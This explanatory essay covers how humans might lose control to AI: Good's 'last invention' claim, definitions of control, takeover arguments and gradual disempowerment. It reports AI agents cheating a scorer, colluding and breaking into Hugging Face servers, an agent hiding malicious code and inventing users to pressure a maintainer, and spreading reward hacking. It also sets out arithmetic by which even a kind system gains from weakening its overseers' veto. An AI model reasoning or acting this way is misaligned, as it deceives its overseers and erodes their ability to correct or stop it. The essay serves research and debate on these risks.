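# Loss of human control to AI systems that run society, and the claim of a last invention

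## The claim of a last invention and the meaning of control

The last-invention claim is that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would make further human invention unnecessary, provided it stayed under control. The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing, published it in 1965. It became a common starting point for writing about artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability. It also raises the question of whether people who no longer needed to invent would still make consequential decisions, though Good treated this only in passing. Consequential decisions are those that seriously affect someone's life, liberty, livelihood or rights, or the direction of a society. Courts, ministries, armies, banks and employers make them every day.

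Writers disagree about what would happen to such decisions. Some expect a takeover, in which AI systems gain power against the will of the people who run them. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which people and institutions delegate one function after another until human influence is gone, although no one has seized power. Still others expect people to stay in charge of machines far more capable than themselves, and whether people should do so is a separate dispute. All of these positions depend on some notion of control, a word that Good used without defining.

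### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

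Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. Good's definition implies that the machine could design machines, because it covers all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion also requires that improvements not become so much harder to find that progress stalls. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" happen but gives little argument for it. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) takes the possibility of self-reinforcing improvement seriously but notes that diminishing returns could undermine it. Strictly speaking, the last-invention claim doesn't depend on an explosion, because a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual task makes human invention unnecessary even if it never builds a successor. An explosion would let machines surpass people faster and by a wider margin, which matters more for control than for invention.

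Good's condition about docility requires the machine to explain how to control it, rather than assuming that people would already know. But the explanation would be worth following only if the machine were already docile, or at least honest, so the condition assumes part of what it is meant to secure.

Good did answer some objections. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one at twice the cost. He also addressed the worry that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, replying that it could improve itself bit by bit instead.

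Good was writing as an advocate. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that the sign of this figure was uncertain. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant.

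Good had been blunter six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report for IBM. It described a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that would design a better one. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The 1965 paper instead made safety depend on the machine's docility. Good also worried in 1959 that the transition might be too short. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it approached a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many. He favoured work on ordinary computers partly because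 it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

His dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on these dates, but the errors are a reason to discount his confidence in it.

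In *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat (2013) turns the claim into a warning. He complains that people who quote the passage almost always drop both the opening sentence about survival and the closing condition about docility. With the condition restored, "last" can mean either that people need no other inventions or that this one leaves nobody able to make another. Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, reflects the second meaning, and he found some support for it in Good's own papers. In 1998, at eighty-two, Good wrote a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association. He wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to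 lemmings.

This is slight evidence about machines, since it consists of a few lines in a playful note that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. His reason for changing his mind is more interesting than the change itself. He was concerned about rivalry between states, which making one machine docile would not settle.

### From the last invention to the last decision

Discussions of Good tend to conflate three claims. The one Good made is that people *need not* invent any more, which is about necessity. The other two are that people *no longer* invent, which is about what they do, and that people no longer *decide*, which is about who holds authority.

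People could go on inventing without needing to, much as they still play chess although programs beat all of them. They could also stop well before any machine met Good's definition, if companies found that machines did research more cheaply. How far this has already happened is a matter for evidence. Neither the end of the need for human invention nor the end of human invention itself would by itself end human decision-making. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) treats invention and decision-making separately. It describes a world in which machines tackle the hardest problems of science and human scientists might have to take a lesser role, but people still hold authority. Machines make "suggestions" in politics and economics, robots take orders from people, and the United Nations eventually controls a single oracle.

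The same essay suggests that the line between giving advice and having control might be thin. Good expected the machine's suggestions to be effective if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, where they would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government, though no human in the story approves the merger. Good was half joking, but in both passages machines with no formal authority end up determining important outcomes.

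Good's claim leads to the end of human decision-making only with at least three further premises. One is that machines are also better at deciding, or faster where speed matters. Good's definition partly covers this, since working out the best means to an end is intellectual work. It does not cover whether a machine could be better at choosing the ends, which may not be a matter of skill at all. Speed can be enough even if the machine's judgement is no better, for example when an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to decide.

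The next premise is that authority passes to the machines. Skill alone does not confer authority. Finance ministers, for example, overrule economists who know more than they do. Machines would have to seize authority, or people would have to delegate it by letting an AI system make decisions that a person or an institution used to make.

Finally, the transfer has to be irreversible. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates has given up an important decision, but it keeps final authority because it can take the power back by passing a law. Someone who rejects any one of these premises can accept everything Good wrote about invention and still expect people to keep making the decisions.

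The premises are also less demanding than they look, because none of them requires ultraintelligence. A machine that is merely faster than a clerk could satisfy all three for an office's decisions if the staff had forgotten how to work without it. The end of human invention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the end of human decision-making.

### What it means to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, whereas control is usually understood as a relation between a controller and the thing it controls, so that losing control of AI means failing to constrain what an AI system does. The definition excludes goals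 that come true whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising, and goals that nobody can reliably achieve, such as winning the lottery without cheating.

Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company, a state or a group as loose as a research community. They need four things to be in control. Chin and colleagues return several times to the example of a delivery company, which illustrates all four once a few details are added.

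The company must be able to set goals and reset them. It aims to deliver parcels on time at a reasonable cost, but if bad weather closes a road, it must be able to change the plan by rerouting, delaying or cancelling the delivery. It also needs a working control loop, which is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. At the depot, this means finding out where the trucks are and which roads are open, choosing what to do, giving the instruction and checking what happened. If the tracking data are false or nobody acts on the instruction, the loop is broken, even if every other part works.

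Capacity comes next. Chin and colleagues call it requisite variety, a term from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. The company must have enough trucks, drivers and possible responses to handle the disturbances it faces. A firm that copes in an ordinary week but collapses before every holiday does not have enough. Capacity also doesn't count if the firm's own rules prevent its use.

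The remaining requirement is alignment among the parts. Drivers' own goals must fit the company's where they affect the work. A driver learning the guitar after work doesn't affect the company, but one who would rather dump the parcels than deliver them does, so the company offers bonuses and sets rules.

Capacity and alignment often trade off against each other. A driver with wide discretion can deal with more surprises, but can also do more things the company would not want. Tighter rules reduce both. The same trade-off arises when an institution delegates to an AI system. The more the system can handle unaided, the more the outcome depends on whether its goals fit the institution's.

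Under this definition, control comes in degrees and can be held at different levels. The company does not steer the truck, and a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep, yet both are in control of what they set out to do. Giving up small decisions can even help people keep control of large ones. The number of decisions machines make is therefore a poor measure of human control. One has to ask who has lost control and over which goals.

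People can also lose control without anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts but no machine acquires it. On this view, people can lose control to systems far less capable than those Good had in mind, and have been doing so for a long time.

That breadth can be criticized, because if a botched software deployment and the subjection of humanity are both losses of control, the term does little to separate a nuisance from a catastrophe. An earlier proposal by Stix and colleagues helps by grading losses by severity and persistence. Persistence is the same idea as the premise about recovery, since people have lost a decision, rather than delegated it, if they cannot take it back.

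A more radical objection holds that nobody ever controlled a society, so there is no control to lose. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can only perturb a political system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions and watching how a system responds is imperfect but meaningful control if it reliably produces the intended result. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A government that can usually bring inflation down has more control over its economy than one that cannot, even though neither steers it the way a driver steers a truck.

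### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales asks a narrower question, namely what people would lose if AI systems actively seized power, and separates three answers.

Domination is the illegitimate power of one party over another, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has legitimate power over the players, because they consent to it and it benefits them, so it would be strange to call them disempowered. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a good life for themselves, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether voters or a single dictator would have held that influence.

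One of these can occur without the others. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society on it, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which people have no say. Nobody in that scenario goes hungry or takes orders from a machine, but humanity is largely disenfranchised. Of the three forms, disenfranchisement is the closest to the statement that people no longer decide, but the example shows that we can't tell from that statement alone how badly off people would be.

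Bales's main point is that people would not necessarily become powerless if AI systems became powerful. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but many people can gain the power to get things done at the same time. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and influential, and the patients gain abilities too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this concerns the power to get things done. An argument that humans would be disempowered must also show something about how the systems would acquire or use that power, such as that they would take resources people need or that force would serve them better than trade. Bales regards the existing arguments for the strongest such claims as speculative.

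AI systems might also influence civilisation through human choices, by shaping what people believe and want. This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three forms. Bales mentions it but does not count it as disenfranchisement, although it raises similar issues. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, it would be a failure in the setting of goals, because people would still get what they asked for, but AI systems would determine what they asked for.

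### In, on and out of the loop

Control over a society is hard to observe, but a person's role in a single decision is easier to see. Three expressions describe this role, and they come partly from the debate on autonomous weapons.

The American air-defence system Patriot selects targets by itself using criteria that programmers define, but according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, it cannot engage one until a person presses a "Confirm" button. That person is *in the loop* because the machine's decision takes effect only after they approve it. If engineers changed the system to fire at whatever it selected unless the operator pressed "Cancel" within a few seconds, the operator would be *on the loop*, watching a machine that acts by itself and able to intervene. If they removed the operator and the button, people would be *out of the loop*. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli,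 2026) cites definitions for weapons that make the same distinctions, with a human able to override an on-the-loop system and no human input of any kind in an out-of-the-loop system.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, put the distinction in causal terms. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which cannot produce a decision without them. A person on the loop is outside the process, which would finish without them, but they can prevent, change or override the result. If the operator falls asleep, the real Patriot launches no missiles, while the altered version launches every one. An operator of the altered version who watches closely and sees no reason to cancel is still doing the job, because they would have vetoed a bad shot.

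Having a person in the loop is the stronger safeguard in the sense that nothing happens without them, but the term doesn't specify what they do. Someone who presses "Confirm" by reflex is as much in the loop as someone who checks every track on the screen. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from Baum and Laux's account that human oversight proper belongs on the loop, because overseeing a process means standing outside it with the power to correct it.

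The expressions also apply to one decision at a time. In all three versions of the battery, people wrote the targeting criteria, chose to deploy it and could withdraw it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports that European Union guidelines from 2019 also use the term human-in-command, for people who keep ultimate authority over a system even where it runs autonomously. A state can thus be out of the loop for each shot and still be in command of its air defence, just as the delivery company controls its deliveries without driving the vehicles. This arrangement fails if the officers in command no longer understand what the battery is doing, or if switching it off has become too dangerous.

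Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift along this scale to humans on the loop. These expectations do not show what organisations have done. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Another, who worked on defence surveillance, described a limit that better technology would not remove, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

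## The view that machines would take control

Organisations that give a machine more discretion as they come to trust it assume they can require human approval again if something goes wrong. People who expect a takeover doubt that this will still be possible once AI systems are capable enough.

Alan Turing expressed this view before Good's paper, in a 1951 talk for BBC radio titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage people would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing explained why machines would become more able than people, but not why they would use that ability to take control, and later writers have mostly worked on that second question.

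In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not share human values. He also argued that the same means are useful for very different final goals. He added that a system too weak to win a conflict would have reason to cooperate until it was strong enough. If so, a system's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that its aims are good.

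In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared people's prospects with those of gorillas. Few people wish gorillas harm, yet the species' survival depends on what humans decide to do with forests, because humans are more intelligent. The comparison makes it plausible that a gap in ability is enough for one side to lose control, even if the other is not hostile. It is weaker as a forecast, since gorillas did not design humans. Russell concluded that engineers should design machines to remain unsure what people want and to defer to them.

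Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful about design. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than build them, adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well without knowing what aims the process has produced. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar mismatch between what machines are trained to do and what they end up pursuing, and conclude that a superhuman system made with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

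### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, was known for a more moderate view. He expected a relatively gradual and manageable transition, although his 2019 essay described how people might lose control slowly. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he announced in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit arm to work on reducing it.

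Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, where he argued that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would reduce the risk by slowing development, but thought it would still be exceptionally high. His estimate for the next year alone was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

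These figures are best read as one well-placed expert's judgement. Christiano's definition specifies the outcome but not how it comes about, so the figures cover more than a sudden seizure of power. Part of his roughly 50% estimate may come from futures in which people had already handed over most of the power.

Other experts disagree widely. Bales cites Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, calling the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Bales himself guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was a not unreasonable estimate. His figure isn't directly comparable to Christiano's, because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

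### The premises

The argument starts from how companies train AI systems, which is by rewarding outputs that score well with people or on automated tests. A high-scoring output may still not be what people want, as when code passes every test but is wrong. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Hinton's remark that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. Training favours whatever tendencies produced good scores, and many different aims could have done so, including roughly the right ones, so a trained system need not have a high score as its aim. Bales mentions that rewards might instil firm restrictions on means, or that developers might achieve enough control, though imperfect, to secure minimal respect for humans.

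The next premise is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. For example, money helps with most goals, and so does staying switched on. The premise applies only to systems that choose actions because those actions promote some goal. Developers may build such systems deliberately, because an AI that can be given a goal is useful.

Some mathematics supports this. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a corridor that leads to three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest, there is a three in four chance that it will enter the corridor. *The Veto Variable*, by the mathematician Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026), summarises theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues which similarly show that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options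 open. Many environments where an agent can be shut down have those symmetries.

However, the theorems count possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that even randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain behaviour, and that the strength of the bias depends on how the random choice is set up. He finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards self-preservation. He thinks an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival.

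Finally, the argument requires that a more capable system would win a conflict with people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a person can predict the loss without predicting the moves. Bales adds that AI systems may come to outnumber people and already operate inside military and economic institutions. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that a system could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. Christiano does not picture a war with humans on one side and machines on the other. If a government tried to shut AI down during such a conflict, the public might not be able to tell whether the machines or the government had caused the trouble.

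The chess comparison assumes an equal start. A grandmaster who begins without a queen can lose to a decent amateur, and people begin with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switches. How long this advantage lasts depends on what people hand over beforehand and on whether AI systems would cooperate with one another. Bales notes that AI systems might be better able to cooperate with one another than with humans, but that humans might also have something to offer them.

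### Why a benevolent goal may not be enough

One natural reply is that developers could simply give a system a kind goal. Clark argues that even a kind goal can supply a reason to weaken people's power to override the system. In simplified form, suppose a system expects to achieve an amount X of its goal if people leave it alone and a smaller amount Y if they intervene. If p is the probability that they intervene, the system should expect

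(1 − p)X + pY = X − p(X − Y).

This figure rises as p falls, whatever the system's goal. A system devoted to human welfare can't serve that goal by killing everyone, but it can lower p without hurting anybody. It might make itself indispensable, or persuade its overseers that intervention is never necessary. People would then still have a veto but never use it, and in time they might lose the ability to use it.

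The overseers' own welfare gives a system little reason to leave them in control, because they are usually few. Suppose ten people hold the veto over a system that serves a million and counts everyone's welfare equally. Even if gaining power over those ten ruined their lives completely, total welfare would fall by only one hundred-thousandth. A system that expected to achieve 1% more of its goal without the veto would still gain by removing it.

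Clark acknowledges that this argument about incentives has limits. Behaving well also lowers p, and may be the easiest way to do so. If every way of weakening the veto would hinder the system's goal more than help it, the system has no reason to weaken the veto, even if it would do better without one. The argument also assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. A system that thinks people might override it because it has made a mistake has a reason to preserve their ability to do so, since an override could bring it closer to its real objective. Russell wants engineers to build this kind of system. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving systems deliberately incomplete preferences, so that Clark's arithmetic does not apply to them. It is still unclear whether today's systems treat their goals as settled in the sense the argument requires.

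### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, people had to assess these premises mostly by argument. In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI, the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the most detailed outside account of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

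OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. These agents usually began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

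Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify an answer obtained the wrong way. Most of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about this scorer or deceive it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, and that the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting what they had, without attacking anyone.

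METR had an AI model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in gaining access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally, and 21 spoke of helping their peers. The categories overlap, and METR had no time to check the tags in detail. One of the two models whose copies had taken part in the attack also did much of the analysis, so METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

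The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and a few held back. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it amounted to manipulating a person. Such objections rarely made a difference. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

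According to Field, Christiano described an earlier incident in 2026, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent concealed what it had done and invented users to put social pressure on the maintainer. This is a small but clear case of a system treating human oversight as an obstacle to its task.

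### Cheating that spreads

Nobody can rerun an incident with one thing changed to find out what caused the agents to behave as they did. Sumer Vaid (2026) did something close to that on a smaller scale in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Honest agents therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, and agents that cheated passed it.

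Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", the rate rose to 94%, compared with 4% among agents that saw only honest work.

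Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on later problems. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

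Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the carry-over of cheating to a new problem mostly disappeared, and all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on their second problem. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and all used one kind of task, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

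Vaid's work adds to the takeover argument by showing that one visible violation was often enough to make agents misbehave together. This matters because a thousand copies of a system are a thousand times as dangerous as one only if they tend to do so. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws the more general lesson that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe in groups.

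Agents in groups can also dissent. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on 71 open mathematical problems, and one of them found a flaw in the system that checked the proofs. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that a way to exploit the flaw spread through a shared library, but other agents challenged it without any prompting. About 14% of the agents cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Some of the agents at OpenAI had considered reporting what they saw but concluded that they had no way to do so. Vaid's and DeepMind's agents had a way to raise problems, which may partly explain why more of them objected.

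### Whether a test score amounts to power

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that it has much to do with takeover. The agents at OpenAI wanted to pass a test. Many lost interest in Hugging Face when it yielded nothing useful about the scorer, and some that were locked out just noted it and waited. They seldom tried to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer they imagined. Several gave up their own runs for the group, which one would not expect from a system intent on survival.

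The usual reply is that the argument never assumed power would be the final goal. The agents sought login credentials, computing infrastructure and administrator rights, all useful for many purposes, and obtained some of them for the sake of a score. This supports a modest form of the premise about resources, because agents with a narrow goal acquired broadly useful means at other people's expense. Their self-sacrifice is also consistent with the reply, since agents that care about a shared result can serve it without surviving. It also matches Gallow's finding that the case for self-preservation is weaker than the case for preserving goals and options.

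The evidence does not show AI systems with the kind of goals a takeover would require. An agent whose goal ends with its test has little reason to take over a country. Its goals would have to last longer and be harder to satisfy. Research on training gives one reason to think goals might change in this way. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on tasks and then also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this other misbehavior, so developers have some influence over how far it spreads.

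Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She bases this on its scale, the cooperation among agents, the ambition of their projects and their deceptiveness. Another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring while staff handed over more of the company's work. By the time the agents controlled AI development, governments and armies might depend on AI. The later steps require people to delegate a great deal voluntarily, so this path combines takeover with gradual disempowerment. Her percentage is an impression, and the remaining steps may be harder than those the agents have already taken.

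Sceptics can also point out that people found the incidents and stopped them, though the timeline only partly supports this. At the start of July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage at OpenAI, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI told METR that it dealt with the weakness, erased the agents' messages on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating again. The attack that followed ran undetected for days, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some external process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, but intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued.

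The objection still has some merit. OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters against hacking for these tests, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The agents also left a long written record of their plans, and people could still shut them down. By Christiano's definition, nothing close to a takeover had occurred. Cotra answers that agents putting the same effort into hiding from people could have done much better, and that the next warning may be less obvious. So the incident is fair evidence that people can recover from agents that do not hide, but it provides little evidence about agents that do.

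### Observations that would change the odds

The premise about scores has the most support and is the easiest to test further. Confidence in it should fall if new models, like Claude Opus 5.5, report impossible tasks instead of cheating, and keep doing so in ordinary use and in groups. It should rise if developers correct the rewards that encouraged cheating and cheating returns in another form. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR wants outside investigators to examine that, and whether a company's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

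The premise about resources and interference is best tested in cases where power no longer helps with the assigned task. It would be considerably more credible if agents kept stolen access after finishing their work, or hid from people when no score was at stake, and less credible if they gave up access they no longer needed and accepted shutdown even when it meant failing. It would also help to know whether the agents at OpenAI would have done something worse if the task had seemed to call for it, but METR had no mandate to examine this.

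Evidence about who would win a conflict is harder to get, because nobody can safely stage a realistic one. It would be a serious warning sign if an AI operation inside a company survived after staff found it and tried to remove it. It would be reassuring if people, helped by weaker but more trusted models, repeatedly caught stronger systems that were trying to hide in exercises. At the end of August 2026, Cotra forecast that within about six months leading agents would be capable of establishing a hidden operation.

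Tests that find no bad behaviour will be hard to interpret. Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour in response. A well-behaved system and one waiting for a chance to take control may look the same in a test, so observations from real use, and from tests that a system fails to recognise, should carry more weight than a clean score on other tests.

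## The view that people would hand over control step by step

Gradual disempowerment could happen even in a world that used only AI systems with no hidden aims. Such systems would have nothing to conceal in a test, and the world would be safe from most kinds of takeover. But each decision to delegate would make sense to whoever made it, and together the decisions would leave people unable to take control back.

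### From Butler to automated production

The writer Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in 1863 by the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life and argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He expected machines to gain supremacy in this way and to keep people as domestic animals, as people keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he admitted that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, since people had good reason to help them do so.

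Butler's letter is playful and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If readers object that this is impossible, he replies, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done". He judges whether people have lost control by whether they can still give up their machines. That test is too strict, because a society that can't give up its ploughs still decides what to plant. Butler developed the letter's ideas in *Erewhon*, the novel that Turing mentioned in his 1951 talk.

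A later version focuses on decisions. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage that had troubled him before he knew who wrote it. The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

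Kaczynski suggested that people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, not that people would knowingly hand over power or that machines would seize it. Society would grow so complex that people could no longer make the decisions that kept it running, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He explained why people would take each step and why they couldn't go back, but not why people who saw the danger would carry on. Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, and Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with that prospect, but people who worry about gradual disempowerment see getting used to it as part of the problem.

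Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that people might not see the danger clearly, because the things they measure would be improving. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick score shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes people better at reaching goals that have such scores, which widens the gap between those goals and the ones that are hard to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and a powerful system that tries to lower reported crime may do both.

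At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, people would need machines for that job too, and those machines would also work by trial and error towards some measurable target. Christiano expected informed people to disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people could not simply reverse course because they would have no other way of running things and the system would be powerful enough to stop them. He also supposed that most of the actors in the world would by then be AI systems, which would not want to go back. This last point is close to a takeover scenario, because the machines now have wishes that conflict with people's.

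The AI researcher Andrew Critch explained why people might keep handing over control even if they did see the danger. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes companies that adopt software to assist their managers. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than companies run by people. Together they form a self-sufficient "production web". Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and courts see no harm because goods are cheap. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and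 oxygen.

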